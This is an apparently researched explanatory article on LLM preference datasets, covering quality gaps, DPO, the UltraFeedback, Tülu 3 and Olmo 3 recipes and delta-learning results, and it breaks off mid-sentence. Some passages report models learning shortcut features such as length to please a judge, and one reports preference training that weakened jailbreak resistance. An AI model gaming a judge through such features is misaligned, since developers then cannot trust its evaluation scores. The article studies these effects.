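# Preference datasets with large quality gaps labelled by a strong external judge: what they achieve and how they can overfit

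## What is a preference pair, and what makes its quality gap large?

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or a language model has marked as better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the quality gap is how much better the chosen response is. A preference dataset is a collection of these pairs. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use such datasets late in training to improve the answers of a model that already writes fluent text. In many datasets, other language models write both responses, and a judge, also a language model and usually stronger than the one in training, decides which is better. For the widely used dataset *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality.

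Two invented pairs show a large quality gap and a small one. In the first, a user asks, "A recipe for four people needs 300 grams of rice. How much do I need for six?" One response calculates 75 grams per person and gives a total of 450 grams. The other adds 200 grams for the two extra people and gives a total of 500. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 gives them 9 and 3. In the second, a user wants one sentence inviting colleagues to a retirement lunch. One response is "Maria retires this week, and we would love you to join us for a farewell lunch on Friday." The other is "Come to lunch on Friday and help us give Maria the send-off she deserves." The judge gives them 9 and 8, and a different judge might well reverse the order.

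The rice pair has a large gap because one answer is wrong, and almost any competent reader would say so. The invitation pair has a small gap because both sentences work. But once the developer has recorded which response won, both dataset entries have the same format: a prompt, a chosen response, and a rejected response.

### From pairs to a trained model

The simplest way to use a good response is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate it. SFT raises the probability of the 450-gram answer, word by word, and does not use the rejected answer.

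To learn from the comparison itself, developers need a link between quality and preference. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, write it as

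$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A judge's 1-to-10 scores are not guaranteed to be rewards on this scale, but if they were, a reader would pick the better invitation, which scored 1 point higher, about 73% of the time, and the better rice answer, which scored 6 points higher, about 99.75% of the time.

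A reward model is a language model adapted to output such a score. Developers train it on preference pairs, adjusting it until the chosen responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt matters, because adding the same constant to both doesn't change the formula's result. A score of 9 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same as a 9 on another.

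In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. The penalty measures distance using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text.

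Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and the practice runs. They started from a known result: the best possible model under the penalised objective has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives

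$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes their difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the language models themselves can supply. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

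$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected response is $y_r$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO, normally the product of SFT. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a response has become since DPO began. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) defines the "implicit reward" of a response as $\beta$ times the logarithm of its fraction. The implicit margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is everything inside the large brackets.

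Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so for the invitation pair both logarithms and the margin are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the logarithm for the chosen sentence to 5 and lowers the one for the rejected sentence to −15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is now 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss has fallen to 0.13. With $\beta = 0.5$, a difference of only 4 would have given the same margin, so a larger $\beta$ lets the model reach that margin while moving less from its reference. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each pair's gradient is scaled by $\beta$ times $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. That sigmoid starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.12 at a margin of 2, so pairs have less and less effect on training once the model orders them correctly.

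The plain DPO loss does not use the judge's scores, and the rice pair starts with the same loss and weight as the invitation pair. If a wide gap helps, it must help through the text of the two responses and the reliability of the label.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) compares SFT and DPO in a toy experiment where quality is the number of bold section headings in a response. The starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings barely changed it, to 6.1. SFT moved the model towards the example, while DPO moved it in the direction from rejected to chosen, far beyond either response.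 A clear gap can therefore take a model past the quality of its training responses, but it may also make the model exaggerate whatever feature separates them.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why DPO remains in wide use: it needs less compute than methods that sample new responses from the model during training, it works where no program can check an answer, and it provides a better starting point than SFT alone for later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

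### Three quantities behind one word

Papers use "gap", "margin" or "delta" to mean at least three different things. None of them is the quality gap itself, which nobody observes directly.

The judged gap is the difference between the scores that a judge or a reward model gives to the two responses in a pair. It is 6 for the rice pair and 1 for the invitation pair. The generator gap is the difference in capability between the models that wrote the responses, so a developer can know it before reading them. Geng and colleagues relied on this gap when they paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family. They used the size heuristic, which means they always marked the larger model's answer as chosen, without asking a judge. The implicit margin depends on the model being trained and changes at every training step.

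The invented pairs can pull all three apart. Suppose a large model made the slip about the rice, and take the implicit margins midway through DPO:

| Pair | Judged gap | Generator gap | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 6 (9 against 3) | reversed: a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response, a 70-billion one the rejected | 0.2 |
| Invitation | 1 (9 against 8) | large: the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response, the 3-billion one the rejected | 2.0 |

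The rice pair has the larger judged gap, but the invitation pair has the larger generator gap. On the rice pair, the size heuristic would teach the model that six people need 500 grams of rice. The implicit margins show that the model has nearly learned the preference in the invitation pair but has barely begun to learn the one in the rice pair.

The same disagreements appear in real data. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs, it agreed with the size heuristic on 80.5% of them, so in about one pair in five it did not prefer the larger model's response. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared judged gaps with implicit margins on UltraFeedback. Every implicit margin starts at zero, so they first had to give a small model some DPO training on a random sample. They found only a weak correlation, and some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly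 negative judged gap. Judged gaps can also differ between judges. Pairs that one strong reward model had picked for their maximal gap were often ambiguous when scored by another of similar standing.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, explain why the terms get conflated. At the theoretical optimum, a pair's implicit margin equals its difference in reward, but away from that optimum the two can conflict. In one of their examples, a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit margin for the same pair was −5.5, favouring the correct answer. A rule that selects pairs with a large reward margin and a low or negative implicit margin would have given this mislabelled pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. A large judged gap is evidence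 of a large quality gap, but the judge can be wrong.

Such cases are easy to miss because papers use similar terms for different quantities. The "reward gap" in the title of *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* is the implicit margin. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) treats a substantially better chosen response as guaranteeing a large implicit margin, which cannot hold at the start of training, when every margin is zero. Geng and colleagues' "delta" covers two of the quantities, because they varied the generator gap but measured the result by averaging GPT-4o's scores for 10,000 responses from each model. Melikidze and colleagues choose pairs by the gap a reward model predicts before the judge has compared the two responses.

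### Opinions and checks

Whether any of this training works depends on the test, and the tests in this field come in two sorts.

A preference benchmark records a judge's opinion of a model's responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction, and a judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Asking for longer responses can easily inflate it. The same GPT-4 Turbo model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's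 difficulty. Setting the difference in length to zero and recomputing the win rate gives 41.9% and 51.6% for the same two prompts.

Arena-Hard (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) uses 500 difficult prompts that users had given to chatbots. The judge compares each response with a baseline model's on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. MT-Bench (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*) has 80 questions with follow-ups, in fields from role-play to mathematics.

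Other benchmarks have answers that a program can check. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems. In one example, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The total is 72, and a response scores only if its final answer matches exactly. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFEval excludes requests like "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear. The programs make mistakes too (asterisks around a required closing phrase can defeat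 a simple text match), but the mistakes do not depend on anyone's taste.

The rice question could go into GSM8K, but the invitation could appear only in a preference benchmark. A score for the invitation is subjective as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the term in *JudgeProfile*, meaning that judgments vary and no unique objective truth settles them. They add that disagreement alone does not make a score subjective, since two judges can disagree about a fact because one of them is mistaken. Subjective scores need not be arbitrary, however. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

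A preference benchmark records the judge's opinion even when the question has a right answer. In a test on ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when they supplied a reference solution. Current judges are much better at arithmetic, but their scores are still opinions about the answer.

### Three senses of overfitting

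In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. Critics of preference training use "overfitting" for three different failures.

One way to overfit is to push the model's preferences further than the judge's scores justify, which can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes. The scores for the invitation pair imply a preference of about 73%, but the label records only a win. At a margin of 2, the model already implies 88%, and the loss still falls if the margin grows. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, credits Azar and colleagues with demonstrating that DPO easily overfits pairwise labels in this way. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise argues that when preferences are certain or nearly so, DPO fits them at the expense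 of the penalty that should keep the model near its reference.

A preference dataset can also teach shortcut features, which are properties, such as length or bullet points, that predict which response won but aren't what the developer wants to teach. If the chosen responses mostly come from a model that often uses bullet points, then using more bullet points will lower the loss, whether or not the answers improve. Curci and colleagues say that ideally no such feature, taken alone, should predict the label better than a coin toss, a test that a dataset can fail even if its labels are correct.

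The remaining failure is overfitting to one judge's taste. Judges weigh the same qualities differently. Cao and colleagues estimate that one version of Google's Gemma model gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four model families on the same candidates and found that each favoured responses from its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) concludes that anyone collecting preference data must decide which judge to use and which of its biases are acceptable. The standard test for overfitting would miss this failure, because a model that has learned one judge's taste will do just as well on new pairs from that judge. Only a different judge or a checkable task can expose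 it.

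## How are these datasets built?

The standard way to build a preference dataset comes from UltraFeedback, which researchers at Tsinghua University and several partners released in 2023. They collected prompts, sampled responses from many models and had a judge score them. The scores were later used to form pairs. Later recipes follow the same steps but change the source of the responses, the judge and the method of choosing two responses for each pair, which strongly affects the size of the quality gap.

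### UltraFeedback and its successors

Cui and colleagues drew 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared online, and another 20,000 from two collections written largely by language models. The rest were conventional language tasks and questions chosen to test truthfulness.

For each instruction, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to open models with 7 billion parameters. The pool deliberately included several sizes of the same family, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If one family's style appears in both good and poor responses, a model trained on the data is less likely to learn that style as a proxy for quality. To vary the 255,864 responses further, the team gave each model a guiding principle drawn at random from a list.

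The aim was scale and variety rather than wide quality gaps, so the size of the gap depended on which four models were drawn for each prompt. GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca might both answer one prompt, while four models of about equal strength might answer another.

GPT-4 scored each response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores less arbitrary, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of what each score means, asked it to explain each score it gave, and put all four responses into the same request so that it could compare them.

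Some evidence suggests that these precautions helped. In a separate pass, GPT-4 criticised each response by itself and gave it one overall score. A reward model trained on these overall scores matched human preferences on 62.0% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons, while one trained on the average of the four detailed scores matched 65.2%. On three other test sets, the two models were within one percentage point of each other. This experiment doesn't separate the effects of the precautions, because the detailed scores both covered four aspects and came from reading responses side by side.

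The average of four whole-number scores from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values, so two responses can easily tie. Each prompt has four responses, which form six pairs, so the whole dataset has 383,802 possible pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025. Ties are the most likely reason for the missing 11%, because a tied pair has no winner.

DPO normally uses one pair per prompt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes the usual conversion, "binarized" UltraFeedback, in which the response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected one.

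Suppose four responses to the rice question from the previous section score 4.75, 4, 3.25 and 2.5. The top two both reach 450 grams and differ only in how clearly they explain it, while the other two get the sum wrong. The conversion produces a gap of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 with equal probability. In the one case in three where the gap is 0.75, the pair teaches the model to prefer a clearer explanation but teaches it nothing about arithmetic, even though the judge had already found two wrong answers.

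Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 among the open models whose developers used data of this kind. Zephyr's developers trained on UltraFeedback. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the other two, adapted UltraFeedback's procedure. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the institute again sampled four responses per prompt and had them rated from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects, but it used GPT-4o as the judge. For some prompts, it also included an on-policy response, which is one written by the model about to be trained.

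Geng and colleagues put the Tülu 3 data at 271,000 prompts and the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000, or just under one cent per response. They say the OLMo 2 data was built in nearly the same way. The responses had changed more since 2023 than the procedure had. The Tülu 3 pool included Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, both far stronger than most of the models in the 2023 pool. A stronger pool improves the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones.

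### Rules for choosing the pair

Given a set of responses, a developer can choose two at random, pair the best with a random other, pair the best with the worst, or discard pairs whose scores are too close. The size heuristic skips scoring. The table compares these rules by the number of responses the judge must score and the gap each rule tends to produce. It counts responses rather than requests because one request can cover several responses. The gaps are calculated rather than measured, assuming that the scores of different responses to a prompt follow a bell curve, and are given in standard deviations of that curve.

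| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average judged gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 1.1 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 1.4 |
| Best of four against the worst | 4 | 2.1 |
| Best of 30 against the worst | 30 | 4.1 |
| Two at random, discarding gaps below 1 | 2 (about 4 per pair kept) | 1.8 |
| Size heuristic | 0 | depends on the two models |

UltraFeedback's rule requires judging twice as many responses as a random pair does, but it widens the quality gap by only about a fifth. The extra judging mostly improves the chosen response, which lies about 1.0 standard deviations above the average when it is the best of four, and only 0.6 when it is the better of two.

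Random pairs are still useful because they need only one comparison per prompt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* samples two responses to each prompt from the model being trained and labels them with PairRM, a model built to compare responses.

Taking the worst response instead of a random one widens the average gap by half and needs no extra scoring, because the judge has already scored all four. In the rice example, the rejected response would always be the one that scored 2.5. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) applies the same idea to on-policy responses. It scores them with a reward model based on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, then takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Developers can run such a reward model on their own hardware, so they can score more responses without paying for more requests to a commercial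 judge.

A larger pool widens the gap further but costs more to judge. Melikidze and colleagues generate responses from 30 models in 12 families, and the judge has to score all 30 to find the best and the worst. At the Tülu 3 price, that would cost about 28 cents per prompt, or roughly $75,000 for a dataset the size of Tülu 3's.

Judge error also accounts for some of the extra width of the gap. A response can rank first because it is good, because the judge overrated it, or both, and a response can rank last for the opposite reasons. If the judge's errors vary as much as quality does, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the judged gap is error. When the best of 30 responses is paired with the worst, that half would be about two standard deviations of the judged scores.

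Requiring a minimum score difference means discarding data. If the judge scores two random responses to each prompt and the developer keeps only pairs that differ by at least one standard deviation, about 52% of the prompts are lost. The judge therefore scores about four responses for every pair kept, as many as under the four-response rules.

The filter is attractive because developers can apply it to existing datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* tests one such filter, which keeps only pairs whose reward gap is above the 75th percentile. For its own mixture, UltraMix, the paper requires only that a reward model score the chosen response above the rejected one, so any positive gap is enough. It also sets conditions on the prompt's clarity and difficulty, and discards pairs whose chosen response scores too low.

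Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. After the first round of filtering for UltraMix, 31% of the pairs involved requests for information, compared with 38% in the Tülu 3 data, which supplied most of the pairs. The standard for prompt quality was later relaxed to bring back some of these requests and some reasoning questions.

#### Gaps without a judge

The size heuristic lets a developer set the generator gap by choosing the two models. The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs. Using small models also reduces computation. Generating the responses with a 3-billion-parameter model as the stronger of the pair took about 6% of the computation used for the Tülu 3 responses.

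The savings come with some loss of control, because nothing checks individual pairs. Melikidze and colleagues object that the heuristic ties the developer to one model family, whose training may not cover the subject the developer cares about. The heuristic also loses the protection of Cui and colleagues' mixed pool, because every chosen response comes from one model and every rejected response from another.

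Melikidze and colleagues propose a compromise that predicts the gap before paying for a judgment. For each batch of prompts, all 30 models write responses, and a reward model predicts a score for each. The reward model is an ensemble: many small networks make their own predictions from the same underlying features. Their average is the predicted score $\hat r$, and their standard deviation $s$ shows how much they disagree. One of the selection methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair of responses $i$ and $j$ with the largest value of

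$$(\hat r_i + c\,s_i) - (\hat r_j - c\,s_j),$$

where $c$ sets how much uncertainty counts. This is the widest gap that the predictions make plausible. With $c = 1$, a response with a predicted score of 2.5 and a disagreement of 1 beats one with a score of 3 and a disagreement of 0.2 for the upper place, because it might be as good as 3.5. A second method, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling, draws random scores that reflect the same uncertainty, then pairs a response that comes out highest with one that comes out lowest.

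The judge picks the better response from the selected pair only. The new label is added to the dataset, the reward model trains on everything collected so far, and the next batch begins. The judge sees two responses per prompt, as it would with random pairs, but the pair is meant to be closer to best against worst. This reduces only the judging, because all 30 models still have to write responses.

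### The Olmo 3 recipe

The Allen Institute for AI made the quality gap an explicit goal for its next generation of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two preference datasets, one for models that write out their reasoning before answering and one for models that answer directly.

The reasoning dataset relies on the size heuristic alone. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one, both including their reasoning. The team chose this method partly because the older procedure needs a varied pool of models, and few models with openly available reasoning existed at the time. The team had also found that further SFT on the larger model's reasoning made its own model worse, so it looked for another way to use those responses.

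The team filtered the chosen responses, removing those that, for example, mentioned another developer's model or dealt with topics irrelevant to a text model, such as requests to generate an image. It did not filter the rejected responses because it reasoned that their mistakes may provide the contrast that training needs.

The dataset for direct answers has 259,922 prompts and mixes three kinds of pair. For the first kind, the team used the same two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off.

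The second kind uses a judge. In its first attempt, the team replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge and used more recent models to write the responses, but the resulting data was no better than the OLMo 2 data. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the new models were too good, so the best response to a prompt was seldom much better than the others. This fits how pairs are selected, because a pool of only strong models has a smaller spread in quality, and every rule that depends on that spread then produces smaller gaps.

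The team included some responses from weaker models in every set sent to the judge, and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one instead of a random lower-scoring one. Together, these changes raised the average benchmark score. They work by supplying worse responses to reject, not by making the judge more accurate or the chosen response better. Data collection usually aims to gather better responses.

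The third kind covers conversations with several turns. The team extended prompts from the Tülu 3 data in two ways, producing 5,000 conversations with each. In the first, a language model wrote follow-up requests. In the second, the team placed related questions or paraphrases of the prompt, with their answers, before the prompt itself. The two versions of a conversation differ only in the last response, so a weak earlier answer cannot affect the comparison. The last responses came either from the two Qwen3 models or from GPT-4o (chosen) and GPT-3.5 (rejected).

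For chat and multi-turn pairs, the team also limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The prompts were hard to choose in advance. Ettinger and colleagues began with about 100,000 prompts sampled almost evenly across subjects, then tested mixtures in which half of the data came from a single subject. Adding more programming prompts lowered the scores on programming tests. They conclude that the subject of a prompt does not reliably predict what a model will learn from the contrast between its two responses. They then designed nine mixtures by hand and kept the one that performed best. It includes 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback, although new models wrote the responses.

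### How widespread is the practice?

Only open releases show how these datasets are built, because most developers of leading models do not disclose their preference pairs. The size heuristic spread quickly among open models. Melikidze and colleagues report that both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, used it.

In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on AMD hardware. For DPO, they reused 150,000 pairs from the Olmo 3 reasoning data, in the version made for the institute's 7-billion-parameter model, instead of building their own. They give the same justification, that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either.

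This confirms that developers still use wide-gap pairs in 2026, but it is weak evidence that they would arrive at the same design independently, because ready-made pairs are convenient. Every team that uses these pairs trains on the contrast between the same two Qwen3 models, so any flaw this contrast introduces can spread to models from unrelated developers.

### What gaps do public datasets contain?

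A recipe describes the intended gap. To see what the pairs actually contain, *When Data is the Algorithm* scores both responses in every pair of five open datasets with one reward model, FsfairX, which has 8 billion parameters. The datasets came about in quite different ways:

| Dataset | Size | How one response came to be preferred | Spread of judged gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 272,898 pairs | mostly scores from a judge | broad |
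| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | selected from other datasets, with a minimum score for the chosen response | broad |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 scores | broad |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | average of human ratings | close to zero |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | bugs inserted into the rejected program | broad, with many small gaps |

In every dataset except the programming one, the reward model preferred the chosen response in only 70–80% of pairs and the rejected response in the rest. Broad distributions of quality gaps contain many clear wins for the chosen response, but also many near-ties and reversals. In some UltraFeedback pairs, GPT-4 gave both responses the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

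A negative gap does not prove that a label is wrong. The reward model is also not fully independent, because its training data included UltraFeedback. This should, if anything, make it agree with that dataset's labels more often. A second reward model, Skywork, gave similarly shaped distributions for the Tülu 3 and ORPO data, but with more extreme values in both directions.

When Geng and colleagues checked the size heuristic against GPT-4o, its free labels matched GPT-4o's about as often as the labels in four established datasets matched the reward model's. The comparison is loose because both the judges and the pairs differ, but it suggests that paying for a judge does not by itself guarantee cleaner labels.

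The two extremes in the table show that the size of the gap depends on how the responses are produced. HelpSteer2 relied on more than 1,000 human annotators, but most of its pairs contain responses of similar quality, and careful labelling cannot create a gap between them. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the developer created the gap by breaking a working program, and the reward model's scores conflicted with the labels much less often than in HelpSteer2. Even there, some pairs contain two programs that do the same thing, and the chosen one only has more explanatory comments, so the label is reliable but there is almost no difference in correctness.

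An average gap doesn't show this variety. Using GPT-4o to score responses from 1 to 5, Geng and colleagues found an average gap of more than 0.55 points both in the Tülu 3 data and in their own pairs from models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. The Tülu 3 responses scored higher: the chosen ones averaged 4.44, compared with 3.98 for those in the other pairs. An average gap of this size could mean that nearly every pair differs by about half a point, or that a few large differences outweigh many ties and reversals. The reward-model scores indicate that the Tülu 3 data is closer to the second case.

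In most of the five datasets, chosen responses also received higher rewards when the prompt was clearly written than when it was vague. *When Data is the Algorithm* argues that an underspecified prompt moves the probability of preferring either response towards 50%, because readers can reasonably disagree about what the user wanted. The judge of prompt quality rated 35% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 average or worse, while it rated more than three-quarters of those in each of the other four datasets good or excellent.

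## How much do models gain from wider gaps?

Researchers test the value of a wide gap by training copies of one model on different pairs and comparing the copies' benchmark scores. A gap can widen because the chosen response is better or because the rejected one is worse, and a better chosen response might help because it is a better example, regardless of the rejected response. Geng and colleagues therefore started with chosen responses that were worse than what the model being trained could already write.

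### Pairs of weak responses

In one experiment, researchers removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, from 2023. SFT on the chosen responses lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, and lowered its 8-billion-parameter relative's average from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised the two models' original averages to 59.0 and 64.5.

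In a stricter test, the chosen responses came from the 8-billion-parameter model being trained and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, so no chosen response was better than what the larger model could already write. DPO raised the larger model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels swapped lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain would mean little by itself, but the drop with swapped labels suggests that the direction of the gap mattered.

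### Twenty-one datasets

To measure how the size of the gap affects performance, Geng and colleagues compared datasets built from the 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models. Every dataset used the same 100,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 data. The team trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is Tülu 3 before preference training, separately on each dataset. They then plotted each trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks against the average quality gap in its dataset, as judged by GPT-4o on a five-point scale.

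Scores rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although it came from a judge and a mixed pool of models.

For some datasets, the quality gap did not predict the gain. Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32-billion or 14-billion one left the trained model worse than before. During those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected responses were far better than anything the 8-billion-parameter model would write, so training taught it to avoid good answers. Responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose benchmark average was 11.4 points below the starting model's, helped less as chosen responses than their gap predicted.

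So the chosen response has to be roughly as good as the model's own responses. Beyond that, better chosen responses added little. Training on the best preference dataset with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model gave a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. This comparison somewhat disadvantages SFT, because the starting model had already learned from strong responses, including GPT-4o's.

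The figure of 0.55 is less precise than a curve through 21 points makes it look, because the 21 gaps are all differences between seven average scores. The experiment also covers only one model in training, one set of prompts and one judge. Within a single family, a wide gap tends to mean a poor rejected response, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the poor response.

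### Matching Tülu 3

The best-known result came from a larger run, in which Geng and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter model's responses as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. They compared the resulting model with the official Tülu 3 model, which was trained on GPT-4o's labels. The last row of the table leaves out AlpacaEval 2, the only one of the 11 benchmarks that depends on a judge.

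| Benchmark | Before DPO | 3B over 1.5B | Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Average without AlpacaEval 2 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 66.1 |

The 0.4-point lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2. It is also the best result from five random seeds, though the Tülu 3 developers picked their best seed too. "Matched" is therefore accurate, and matching Tülu 3 is still striking for data that needed no strong model. On the other ten benchmarks, the gain over the starting model is 4.4 points.

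Results were similar under several changes. Labelling the same responses with GPT-4o instead of the size heuristic gave a score of 62.9. Preferring responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over those from a 1-billion-parameter one gave 61.1. Training OLMo-2-7B-SFT on the Qwen pairs gave 55.0, against 54.8 with the OLMo 2 data. But Curci and colleagues tried five other pairs of models and report an average gain of only 0.55 points, against 3.18 from an OLMo 2 preference mixture.

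Preference training can make a model less safe when the preferred responses come from the less safe of two models. In the safety tests, Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model was easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5-billion one. Training a model to prefer the larger model's responses cut its average resistance to jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data also reduced it, to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop.

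### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from a gap can work in logistic regression, a far simpler setting than a language model. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. A plane divides the space, and the true label is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The arrow $\theta^*$ is perpendicular to this plane, and a model is an arrow $\theta$ perpendicular to its estimate of the plane. The model's accuracy depends only on the angle between the two arrows. It is 50% at 90 degrees and 80% at 36 degrees.

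Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse one's. Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and nothing happens. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

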